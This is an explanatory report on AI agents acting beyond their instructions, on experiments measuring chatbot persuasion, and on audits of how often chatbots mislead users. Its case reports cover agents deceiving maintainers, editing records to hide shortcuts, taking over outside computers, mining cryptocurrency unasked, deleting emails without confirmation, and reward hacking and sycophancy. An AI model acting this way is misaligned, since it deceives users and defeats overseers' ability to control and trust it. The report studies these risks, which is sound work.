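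In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer, the volunteer who approves changes, to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within about an hour.

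This is the closest any of these cases came to an AI recruiting a human helper, and it failed because one person was careful. AISI says the margin was narrow in several instances.

### Shops, wages and errands

To keep running, an agent has to pay for its computing, and Mythos 5 couldn't get enough money for a phone number. Other agents started with money and permission to trade with it.

In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small automated shop in its office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business, filled the shelves. The shop started with $1,000 and ended with a little under $800. Employees talked Claude into discounts, and it sold a batch of metal cubes for less than it had paid.

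The second phase, later that year, went better, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic gave the shop newer models, better record-keeping and a second agent as its manager, and opened branches in New York and London. Then the *Wall Street Journal* tried a version in its newsroom, where journalists persuaded the agent to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation, and it ended up with a deficit of more than $1,000. Anthropic's staff had also tried to trick the shop, but the journalists were better at it, and real customers would include some professional scammers.

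Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, *Vending-Bench*, in which each agent gets $500 and a vending machine. In the first results, from 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, while a person who tried it once finished with $844. Every model had some runs that failed. In one, Claude treated the machine's $2 daily fee as fraud and tried to report it to the FBI. In a later version that lasts a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000.

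That is a profit of around $20 a day, less than the $24 or more it costs to rent a chip for one small copy of an agent, and the shop did not have to deal with theft or pay rent. One vending machine is a small business, though, and an agent could run several. A better shopkeeper might also be less honest. In another business test, according to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices after describing price-fixing as unethical.

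Alibaba reported that an AI agent in training began using some of the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to make money. Alibaba's security systems detected the mining.

Agents can now hire people for physical jobs. On RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, people advertise their skills and hourly rates to AI agents, which can book them to collect a parcel or go to a meeting. Amodei described this kind of paid helper in his reply to the argument that AI has no body. A *Wired* reporter who signed up in the site's first weeks earned nothing and found that the offers were mostly publicity stunts for AI start-ups. Many people were willing to be hired, but few agents had money and a reason to spend it, and a person had usually supplied both.

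### OpenClaw and copies without weights

OpenClaw, a free program released in November 2025, lets anyone run an AI agent on their own computer, where it acts without waiting for instructions. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that OpenClaw began bulk-deleting the emails of Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, although she had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. Unplugging the computer works well when the agent runs only on that machine and the owner is nearby.

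Moltbook, a discussion site for such agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents in less than a week. They set up a religion with a giant lobster as its figurehead. The agents had posted a little over 100,000 messages, so if that count is right, more than nine in ten had never posted. This suggests something smaller than the society of machines described in the news. It was also hard to tell which posts an agent had come up with and which its owner had asked for.

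Agents like these could multiply cheaply, because they can copy their small text files without copying the model's weights. An agent would rent a server, install OpenClaw on it and send over the files.

Current models can do each of these steps, which are ordinary computer administration. Paying for servers is harder. A few hosting companies offer free ones, and some owners leave a credit card where the agent can use it, but the copies would eventually need an income.

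The copies would also vary. Agents edit their own files, so some copies would end up better at finding free servers or staying unnoticed, and those would leave more copies than the others. Agents could therefore get better at spreading without anyone designing them to. A computer virus would evolve the same way if it could rewrite itself, and the damage would probably be similar too. Viruses cost a lot of money and are hard to eradicate, but they don't threaten civilisation.

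These copies also depend on companies other than the model's supplier. The hosting company can delete the server, and the bank can stop the card. An agent whose model account is closed could switch to one of the growing number of open-weight models hosted by others, but it would still be renting everything it runs on.

So far, people have spread AI agents more effectively than agents have spread themselves. In early 2026, an attacker tampered with an update to Cline, a coding assistant, so that it installed the agent OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

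### How often this happens

Case reports can show that a behavior is possible, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI found 10 in 122, or about one in 12. Both counts may be right, because AISI gave every run an open internet connection and a hard task, while Anthropic counted every run in which Claude might have got online, and Claude presumably had no reason to try in most of those.

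The situation an agent is in seems to affect whether it does harm more than anything else does. When Anthropic built an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. These results can't be turned into a rate for ordinary use because no company has reported how often agents at work face an impossible task with an open connection and no filter.

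There have almost certainly been more cases than the known ones. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach about its first three incidents had noticed the break-in. Few victims could run a search like Anthropic's, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few developers could either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of a test or faked results. That list can only include incidents that somebody noticed and recorded.

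The records may also become less trustworthy. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. These were small trials meant to fool the automatic marker, but human investigators read the same record. The outside team also had only six days at OpenAI and covered mainly one week in July. They had to let OpenAI remove non-public information, though they say that nothing important to their conclusions went unmentioned.

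METR judged in 2026 that agents inside AI companies could probably start an unauthorised deployment, but couldn't sustain one against a serious response. The table uses the four levels of independence from the start of the report, in which level 3 means finding computing power and setting up a copy there.

| Case | Level reached | Human support still needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's four incidents | 1, and briefly 2 (up to 34 hours alone) | The task, Anthropic's computers, an internet connection left open by mistake |
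| Google's three cases | 1 | The same, plus login details that people had left in public |
| Meta's case and OpenAI's at Irregular | 1 | The task, the developer's computers, the same open connection |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 2, and part of 3 (they took over outside computers but set up no lasting copies there) | OpenAI's chips and electricity, and a test that was still running |
| OpenAI agents on the wiki | 1 | The search tasks, OpenAI's computers, a site that anyone could edit |
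| AISI's hacking exercise | 2, for about three days | The task, AISI's computers, deliberate internet access |
| Project Vend | 2, with frequent help | Starting money, people to fill the shelves, tools and repairs to the set-up |
| Simulated vending machines | 2, in a simulation | Starting money, and a simulated world with no thieves |
| Agents on RentAHuman | 1 | An owner's money and instructions, and people to do the job |
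| OpenClaw at home | 1, sometimes 2 | The owner's computer and accounts, and usually a rented model |
| An agent that copies its text files | 3, if it works | A rented server, a rented model and somebody to pay for both |

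## Experiments on how far AI can persuade people

Mythos 5 failed to persuade one careful volunteer to accept its harmful code. A single refusal is weak evidence about how persuasive AI is, but researchers have also measured this directly in experiments with tens of thousands of people. In almost all of them, as in the copying tests, the researchers told the AI what to do, so the results measure how well it can persuade people, not how likely it is to try without being told.

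### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first rate how far they agree with a statement, such as that the government should raise the minimum wage, from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them to one of two groups. The treatment group chats with an AI that argues for the statement, and the control group chats about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Then everyone rates the statement again.

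Because the assignment is random, the two groups differ only by chance at the start. The control group is necessary because ratings change even without the conversation. For example, people who give an unusually high rating the first time tend to give a more ordinary one the second time. If the treatment group's average rises from 50 to 58 while the control group's rises from 50 to 51, the effect of the conversation is 7 percentage points.

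Detecting small effects requires large samples. If ratings typically vary by 25 points between people and each group has 1,000 members, chance alone produces a typical gap of 25 × √(2/1,000), or about 1.1 points, between the groups' averages. Researchers can reduce this chance variation by adjusting for participants' first ratings.

Some studies report the change in the share of people who support a policy, which is also measured in percentage points. A chatbot that moved many people from 48 to 52 on a 100-point scale would raise the average by only a few points but could raise the share of supporters by much more. Effects from different studies are therefore often not comparable.

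### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the largest study so far. It collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models for about nine minutes. The average effect was 9.4 points.

The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions at random. A chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while one told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, a technique that relies on sympathetic listening, both did worse than the plain instruction. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

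Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were the same size but had different later training differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. The chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the second model picked one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. AI companies therefore can't prevent others from having this ability by keeping their best models secret.

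Personal targeting, which many people fear most, added only 0.43 points on average. The researchers tried giving the chatbot a person's own explanation of their views and training it on details such as age, gender and party, but no method added more than a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

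Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from conversation, but in Hackenburg's much larger sample a chat was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a single 200-word message. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found that single messages also changed attitudes in three experiments on 4,829 people, even on polarised subjects such as a ban on assault weapons.

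### Persuasion and accuracy

The chatbots in Hackenburg's 2025 study made 466,769 checkable claims, about 81 per cent of which were accurate. But changes that made a chatbot more persuasive usually made it less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 per cent to 62 per cent. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, but about 30 per cent of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

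When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but wasn't any more persuasive. This is evidence against the explanation that lies persuade better than the truth. It seems more likely that a model told to produce a lot of facts runs out of good ones and starts adding false ones.

In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up. People's answers had almost nothing to do with how many of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. So anyone who wants a persuasive chatbot has little reason to make it accurate, unless they care about accuracy or fear being caught.

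### Against advertisements

Lin and colleagues (2025), writing in *Nature*, tested chatbots before three elections. One of the researchers, Gabriela Czarnek, described the results in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. The participants were more than 2,300 Americans in 2024, over 1,500 Canadians in the week before their 2025 election and over 2,100 Poles in the two weeks before theirs. Each person chatted with an AI that argued for one of the two main candidates.

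In the United States, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot arguing for Donald Trump had a smaller effect on Harris supporters. David Rand, another of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than that of ordinary campaign adverts. The effects in Canada and Poland were about three times as large. When the researchers stopped the chatbot from using facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 per cent in Poland.

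Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed their answer about how they would vote that day.

In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Rand puts the American effect at three to four times that of a standard political advert. That comparison takes its advert effects from earlier studies of other people. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a fairer comparison on immigration by randomly giving participants either an advert or a chat. The adverts raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the figures were 5.9 and 13.6, though the advert figure is an adjusted estimate from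 an earlier experiment. The chatbots were therefore about 1.5 to 2.3 times as persuasive as the adverts, but they took several minutes of people's attention, compared with 30 to 60 seconds for an advert.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that older models only matched the adverts, so the gap is new. The advice to rely on facts also doesn't work for every model. In the 2026 study, instructions to do so made Claude and Grok more persuasive but OpenAI's models considerably less so.

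### Against expert persuaders

The 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The researchers recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They also ran a tournament to find the most persuasive members of the public, and hired professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

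| Persuader | Preparation | Effect (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week with the issues, plus their careers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | About three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Another eight hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 |
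| AI limited to human speed and length | None | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | None | About 13 to 14 |

In the main comparison, none of the human persuaders beat the AI by more than chance would explain. The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write each 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage might therefore be smaller in spoken conversation, where people can't take in 294 words at once.

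Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. These results don't settle whether they were right. The AI was clearly better than trained people at changing opinions on British policy, but listeners can change their opinions without acting against their own interests.

### From opinions to actions

The canvassers also competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had worked for from 2016 to 2023. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and people who had talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more.

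Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes with the AI raised signing by 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

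The methods that changed people's opinions most differed from those that got the most people to sign. Facts about the issue were among the best ways to win agreement but the worst of eight strategies for winning signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the techniques won the most signatures, at 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had disagreed, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who were already sympathetic. A campaign might therefore gain more by using a chatbot to mobilize its supporters than by using it to argue with opponents. However, signing a petition is a much smaller step than helping an AI system to escape, or even voting for a party you dislike.

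### How long the effects last

Much of AI's persuasive effect disappears within weeks. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 per cent remained after a month. According to Vanguard, a third remained after a month in the American election experiment. Chen and colleagues found that more than half remained after five weeks, and that the effect of a human-made video faded at the same rate.

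In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants from the study of expert persuaders for their opinions again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A single chat in January would do very little for a candidate in November, although nobody has measured the effect of talking to the same persuasive chatbot every week.

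### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short chat with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought that people held such beliefs for emotional or social reasons and that evidence would do little to change them.

In *Just the Facts*, the same researchers (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the experiment and investigated why it works. They asked 2,193 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. The AI then argued against it. In the second of two experiments, belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.4 points in a control group that talked about something else. Of those who started on the "true" side of the scale, 23 per cent ended on the "false" side.

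The researchers then changed one feature at a time. Telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, and neither did calling the conversation a debate or halving the length of the AI's replies. A single tailored message produced about 79 per cent of the effect. Only removing the facts and reasoned arguments made a big difference, with the reduction falling from 10.9 points to 3.8. People who distrusted AI still changed their minds, though somewhat less.

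Conversations with AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories even straight after a shocking event, when few facts are known. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conspiracy beliefs fell by about 7 points compared with a control group, roughly half the usual effect. With few facts available in the Trump case, the AI relied more on pointing out how much was still unknown. The evidence on whether these chats made people less suspicious of later events was mixed.

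The same technique can spread conspiracy theories. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a theory and told the AI to argue either for it or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, the AI raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. People thought the AI arguing for the theory gave better arguments and more new information than the one arguing against it, and talking to it raised their trust in AI more. The ordinary GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards, promoted the theory just as readily and about as effectively.

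But the truth had several advantages. An AI arguing against a theory was more than twice as likely to produce a very large change of mind as one arguing for it. After the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second chat corrected its claims, belief fell below its starting level. Most usefully, telling the AI to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and hardly affected its ability to debunk them. GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, almost always refused to promote them.

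This looks inconsistent with the finding that lying didn't help on political issues. The difference may be that a persuader can find plenty of true facts on either side of an argument about the minimum wage, and so doesn't need to invent any, while very few true facts support the claim that the moon landing was faked. If so, an honesty rule would protect people from plain falsehoods much better than from one-sided political arguments. The rule also protects only people who use a chatbot whose owner has kept it.

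### Can people tell what AI made?

People are poor at recognising AI-made media. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found that people were right about 56 per cent of the time, not reliably better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy was 62 per cent for voices, 57 for video and 52 for text. Training and software aids raised the average to about 65 per cent. Generators have improved a lot since those experiments, so people probably do no better on today's fakes.

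Knowing that they are talking to an AI may not do much to protect people from political persuasion. In one of the 2025 experiments, Chen and colleagues had the same chatbot introduce itself to some people as a human and to others as an AI, and found no difference in how much it persuaded them. Whether people see the chatbot as politically biased can matter more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they saw it as biased.

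Recognizing AI matters much more when the lie is about who is speaking, as when a cloned voice asks for money over the phone, because a listener who knew the voice was artificial would hang up.

### From a study to an electorate

Researchers pay people to sit through the whole conversation. A campaign has to find people who are willing to have one, and most voters aren't. Suppose a chatbot moves everyone who talks to it by three points, and 2 per cent of voters do. The effect on the whole electorate is

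0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.06 points.

If only a third of the effect lasts until polling day, the effect on the country falls to 0.02 points. The effect per person in this example is close to what the American experiment found, but the effect on the country is 50 times smaller.

The 2 per cent figure may be too high. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one American firm sent over 3 million texts in the 2026 campaign, and about 35,000 of them, or just over 1 per cent, led to conversations. At that rate, a chatbot would have to send about 86 million texts to talk to 2 per cent of an electorate of 50 million. The voters who reply are probably also more interested in politics than the rest.

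*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a campaign trying to change opinion across a country gains more from reaching more people than from making its message more persuasive. Popular online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely ten times as persuasive as an average one. In 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated that winning over one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 by ordinary methods, but ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand.

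Field experiments can test both whether messages reach people and whether they affect them, and they usually find small effects. Ordinary campaign texts raised turnout in the 2018 American midterm elections by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds*. Evidence on AI persuasion still comes almost entirely from paid participants. University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a randomised trial of AI conversations on WhatsApp, planned for Brazil's October 2026 elections. The trial was designed to reduce conspiracy beliefs about elections, not to win votes.

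A small national effect can still decide a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. An effect of 0.06 per cent on that total would be 3,600 votes, assuming only one side has a chatbot. If both do, much of the effect should cancel out.

AI companies already have the reach that campaigns lack, because people come to their chatbots with questions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* cites an October 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 8 per cent of American adults had used chatbots for information about that year's elections. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that nearly 5 per cent of voters in Britain had used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the local elections in May. If a company slanted its answers and moved 8 per cent of voters by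 three points, the national effect would be 0.24 points, four times that of the text-message campaign in the example.

That is a calculation about what a company could do, not evidence that any company does it. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californian voters a neutral chatbot that drew on the official guide to the November 2024 ballot questions. The chatbot informed them better than the ordinary digital guide did and had no clear effect on how they voted.

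## How often AI systems mislead their own users

A chatbot can leave people with false beliefs even if nobody has slanted its answers. It may invent a fact, agree with a user's mistake, or report work it never did. These problems have different causes, and a model can show one often and another rarely, so a single figure for how often AI misleads people would mean very little.

A hallucination is an invented fact, which is an error rather than deception. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, such as praising a weak business plan because its author is clearly proud of it. Deception here means deception by the model itself, as when an agent hides a shortcut it took. Chatbots also repeat falsehoods they find on the web, and audits of their news answers usually count these together with invented ones.

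### How training produces each

A language model learns by predicting text, and a wrong date can be as plausible in a sentence as the right one. Models then learn to guess because of how developers test them, according to OpenAI researchers cited in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is 20 per cent sure of an answer gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know".

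Penalising wrong answers would change that. If a wrong answer lost *k* points, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when its chance of being right was above *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure.

Sycophancy comes from training on people's preferences. Developers show people several answers, ask which is best, and adjust the model towards the answers they choose. People tend to like answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because ChatGPT had started flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up ratings.

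Agents mostly learn from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, explains in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that such training can teach a model to satisfy the check while skipping the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Models can also learn to hide it. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that if training includes a monitor, evading it may be the most efficient way to earn the reward.

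### Forty-five per cent of news answers

The EBU and BBC study is one of the largest audits of how chatbots answer questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and the organisers didn't choose them to trip up the chatbots. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

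They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Only 20 per cent had significant problems with accuracy, although people often quote the 45 per cent figure as the share of answers that were wrong. The most common problem, in 31 per cent, was sourcing, which includes citing a page that doesn't support the claim or giving no source. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72 per cent of its answers, while none of the other chatbots was above 24 per cent. Leaving Gemini out would lower the 45 per cent figure to about 34 per cent. The four chatbots had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, at 18 to 22 per cent.

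Copilot told Dutch journalists that Francis was the current Pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity produced two quotations that the BBC couldn't find anywhere and altered another. Of the answers that contained direct quotations, 12 per cent had significant problems with those quotations.

Results varied widely by subject. Excluding sourcing errors, 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48 per cent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The chatbots did worst on fast-moving stories, complicated timelines and questions that mix fact with opinion. The same four chatbots would have looked much more reliable on a set of 30 questions like the World Cup one.

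The EBU's members weren't neutral judges, because broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences and the EBU wants regulators to act. But they published many of the bad answers, and errors like the one about the Pope are easy to check. They also asked every chatbot to use the broadcasters' own material where possible. Few ordinary users would do this, and it may have raised the number of sourcing problems.

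The BBC had run a smaller version of the study six months earlier. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent between the two rounds, even though the first had used paid versions of three of the four chatbots. Accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026, after AI companies had released newer models.

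### Ten false claims at a time

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, takes the opposite approach and tests chatbots only on false claims. In each round, it picks ten false claims spreading online and asks each chatbot about every claim in three ways (Euronews, 2025). One question is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards, as a propagandist might. Testing ten chatbots therefore produces 300 answers per round.

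NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that chatbots repeated false claims in 35 per cent of answers in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year before. The headline is accurate, but it omits that the chatbots gave no answer 31 per cent of the time in 2024 and always answered in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives the figures for July 2025.

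| Response | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 20% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim | 51% | 75% | 65% |

The corrections figures for the two Augusts are the remainder after subtracting the other two rows. Chatbots gave more false answers and more true ones in 2025, mainly because they had started searching the web instead of declining to answer. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose from 26 to 35 per cent, well short of doubling. Whether the change was an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with no answer.

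The rate also varied from month to month. In 2025 the chatbots repeated a false claim or gave no answer 40 per cent of the time in June, 25 per cent in July and 35 per cent in August. The claims tested change more in a month than the products usually do. NewsGuard (2025) says that the June claims covered subjects such as the war between Israel and Iran, where false stories spread before accurate reporting was available. With only ten claims in a round, two or three difficult ones can change the average a lot. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time in January 2026, the most recent round that I know of.

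The rankings of individual chatbots are even less reliable, because each chatbot gives only 30 answers. In August 2025, for example, Claude repeated three false claims and Gemini repeated five.

Gemini came second in that test, a few weeks after the broadcasters' journalists had found significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers. Both results can be right, because Gemini was good at rejecting false stories but bad at showing where its information came from.

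### Chatbots against search engines

Unlike the two audits, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with what people would otherwise use. The experiment, run with NewsGuard, used 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot pointed out the mistake.

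On average the chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than search engines, although the marking favoured the search engines. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the false story at all, while a search engine failed only if every relevant link on the first page was false, so it could pass even though a reader might click a false link. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either, and Microsoft Bing's failed to correct the story most of the time.

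Google objected that such questions are "rare" and don't represent normal use. That objection is fair if these rates are read as the share of all answers that are false. For example, if a chatbot misled people on 30 per cent of questions about new propaganda and 2 per cent of all others, and 1 per cent of questions were about new propaganda, its overall rate would be about 2.3 per cent (0.01 × 30 + 0.99 × 2). The objection is weaker as a defence of the product, because wrong answers to these questions can do the most political damage.

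Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had published corrections. Paying for a chatbot may not make its answers more reliable. Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news* found that the paid chatbots gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones.

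How much misleading answers matter depends on whether people check them. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey found that 10 per cent of people use chatbots for news each week and that 44 per cent of those users trust the answers, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Four per cent of respondents said they often or always click through to the original sources, but that figure includes the large majority who don't get news from chatbots. The share could be several times higher among people who do.

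### Agreeing with the user

NewsGuard's leading questions come close to testing sycophancy. The company defends them in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* on the grounds that some people use chatbots to confirm what they already believe. But a chatbot can fail a leading question because it found the false claim on a website, so the results don't measure how much it was going along with the user.

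Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University measured sycophancy more directly in 2025. They gave 11 models descriptions of things people had done and compared the models' verdicts with human ones. The models endorsed the users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. The researchers then ran two experiments with about 1,600 participants. In one, people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became surer they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

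The participants also rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers as better and trusted it more. A company that trains on its users' ratings could therefore make its product more sycophantic without intending to.

These experiments concern personal quarrels, and flattery may have less effect on beliefs about public events. But in conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a chatbot told to argue for a theory made people believe it more. A sycophantic chatbot could have a similar effect without that instruction, on whatever theory the user brings up.

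Training a model to disagree more would cause other errors. When Finnish journalists asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it denied that this had happened and suggested that the journalists were thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

### Agents that cheat

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI risks that includes a test of reward hacking across 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

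The worst model cheats nearly 80 times as often as the best, so making models capable doesn't inevitably make them cheat. Gray Swan's target is a rate very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's ordinary work and even a small rate adds up. If a model with a 0.8 per cent rate met 100 independent chances as tempting as those in the test, the probability that it would cheat at least once would be about 55 per cent (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). At a rate of 4.1 per cent, the probability would be over 98 per cent.

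An agent that uses a loophole and says so has cheated without deceiving anyone. Mazeika's team saw a clearer case of deception when it gave agents freelance jobs. An agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering that the client had ordered, so the client would receive a convincing picture but no 3D model.

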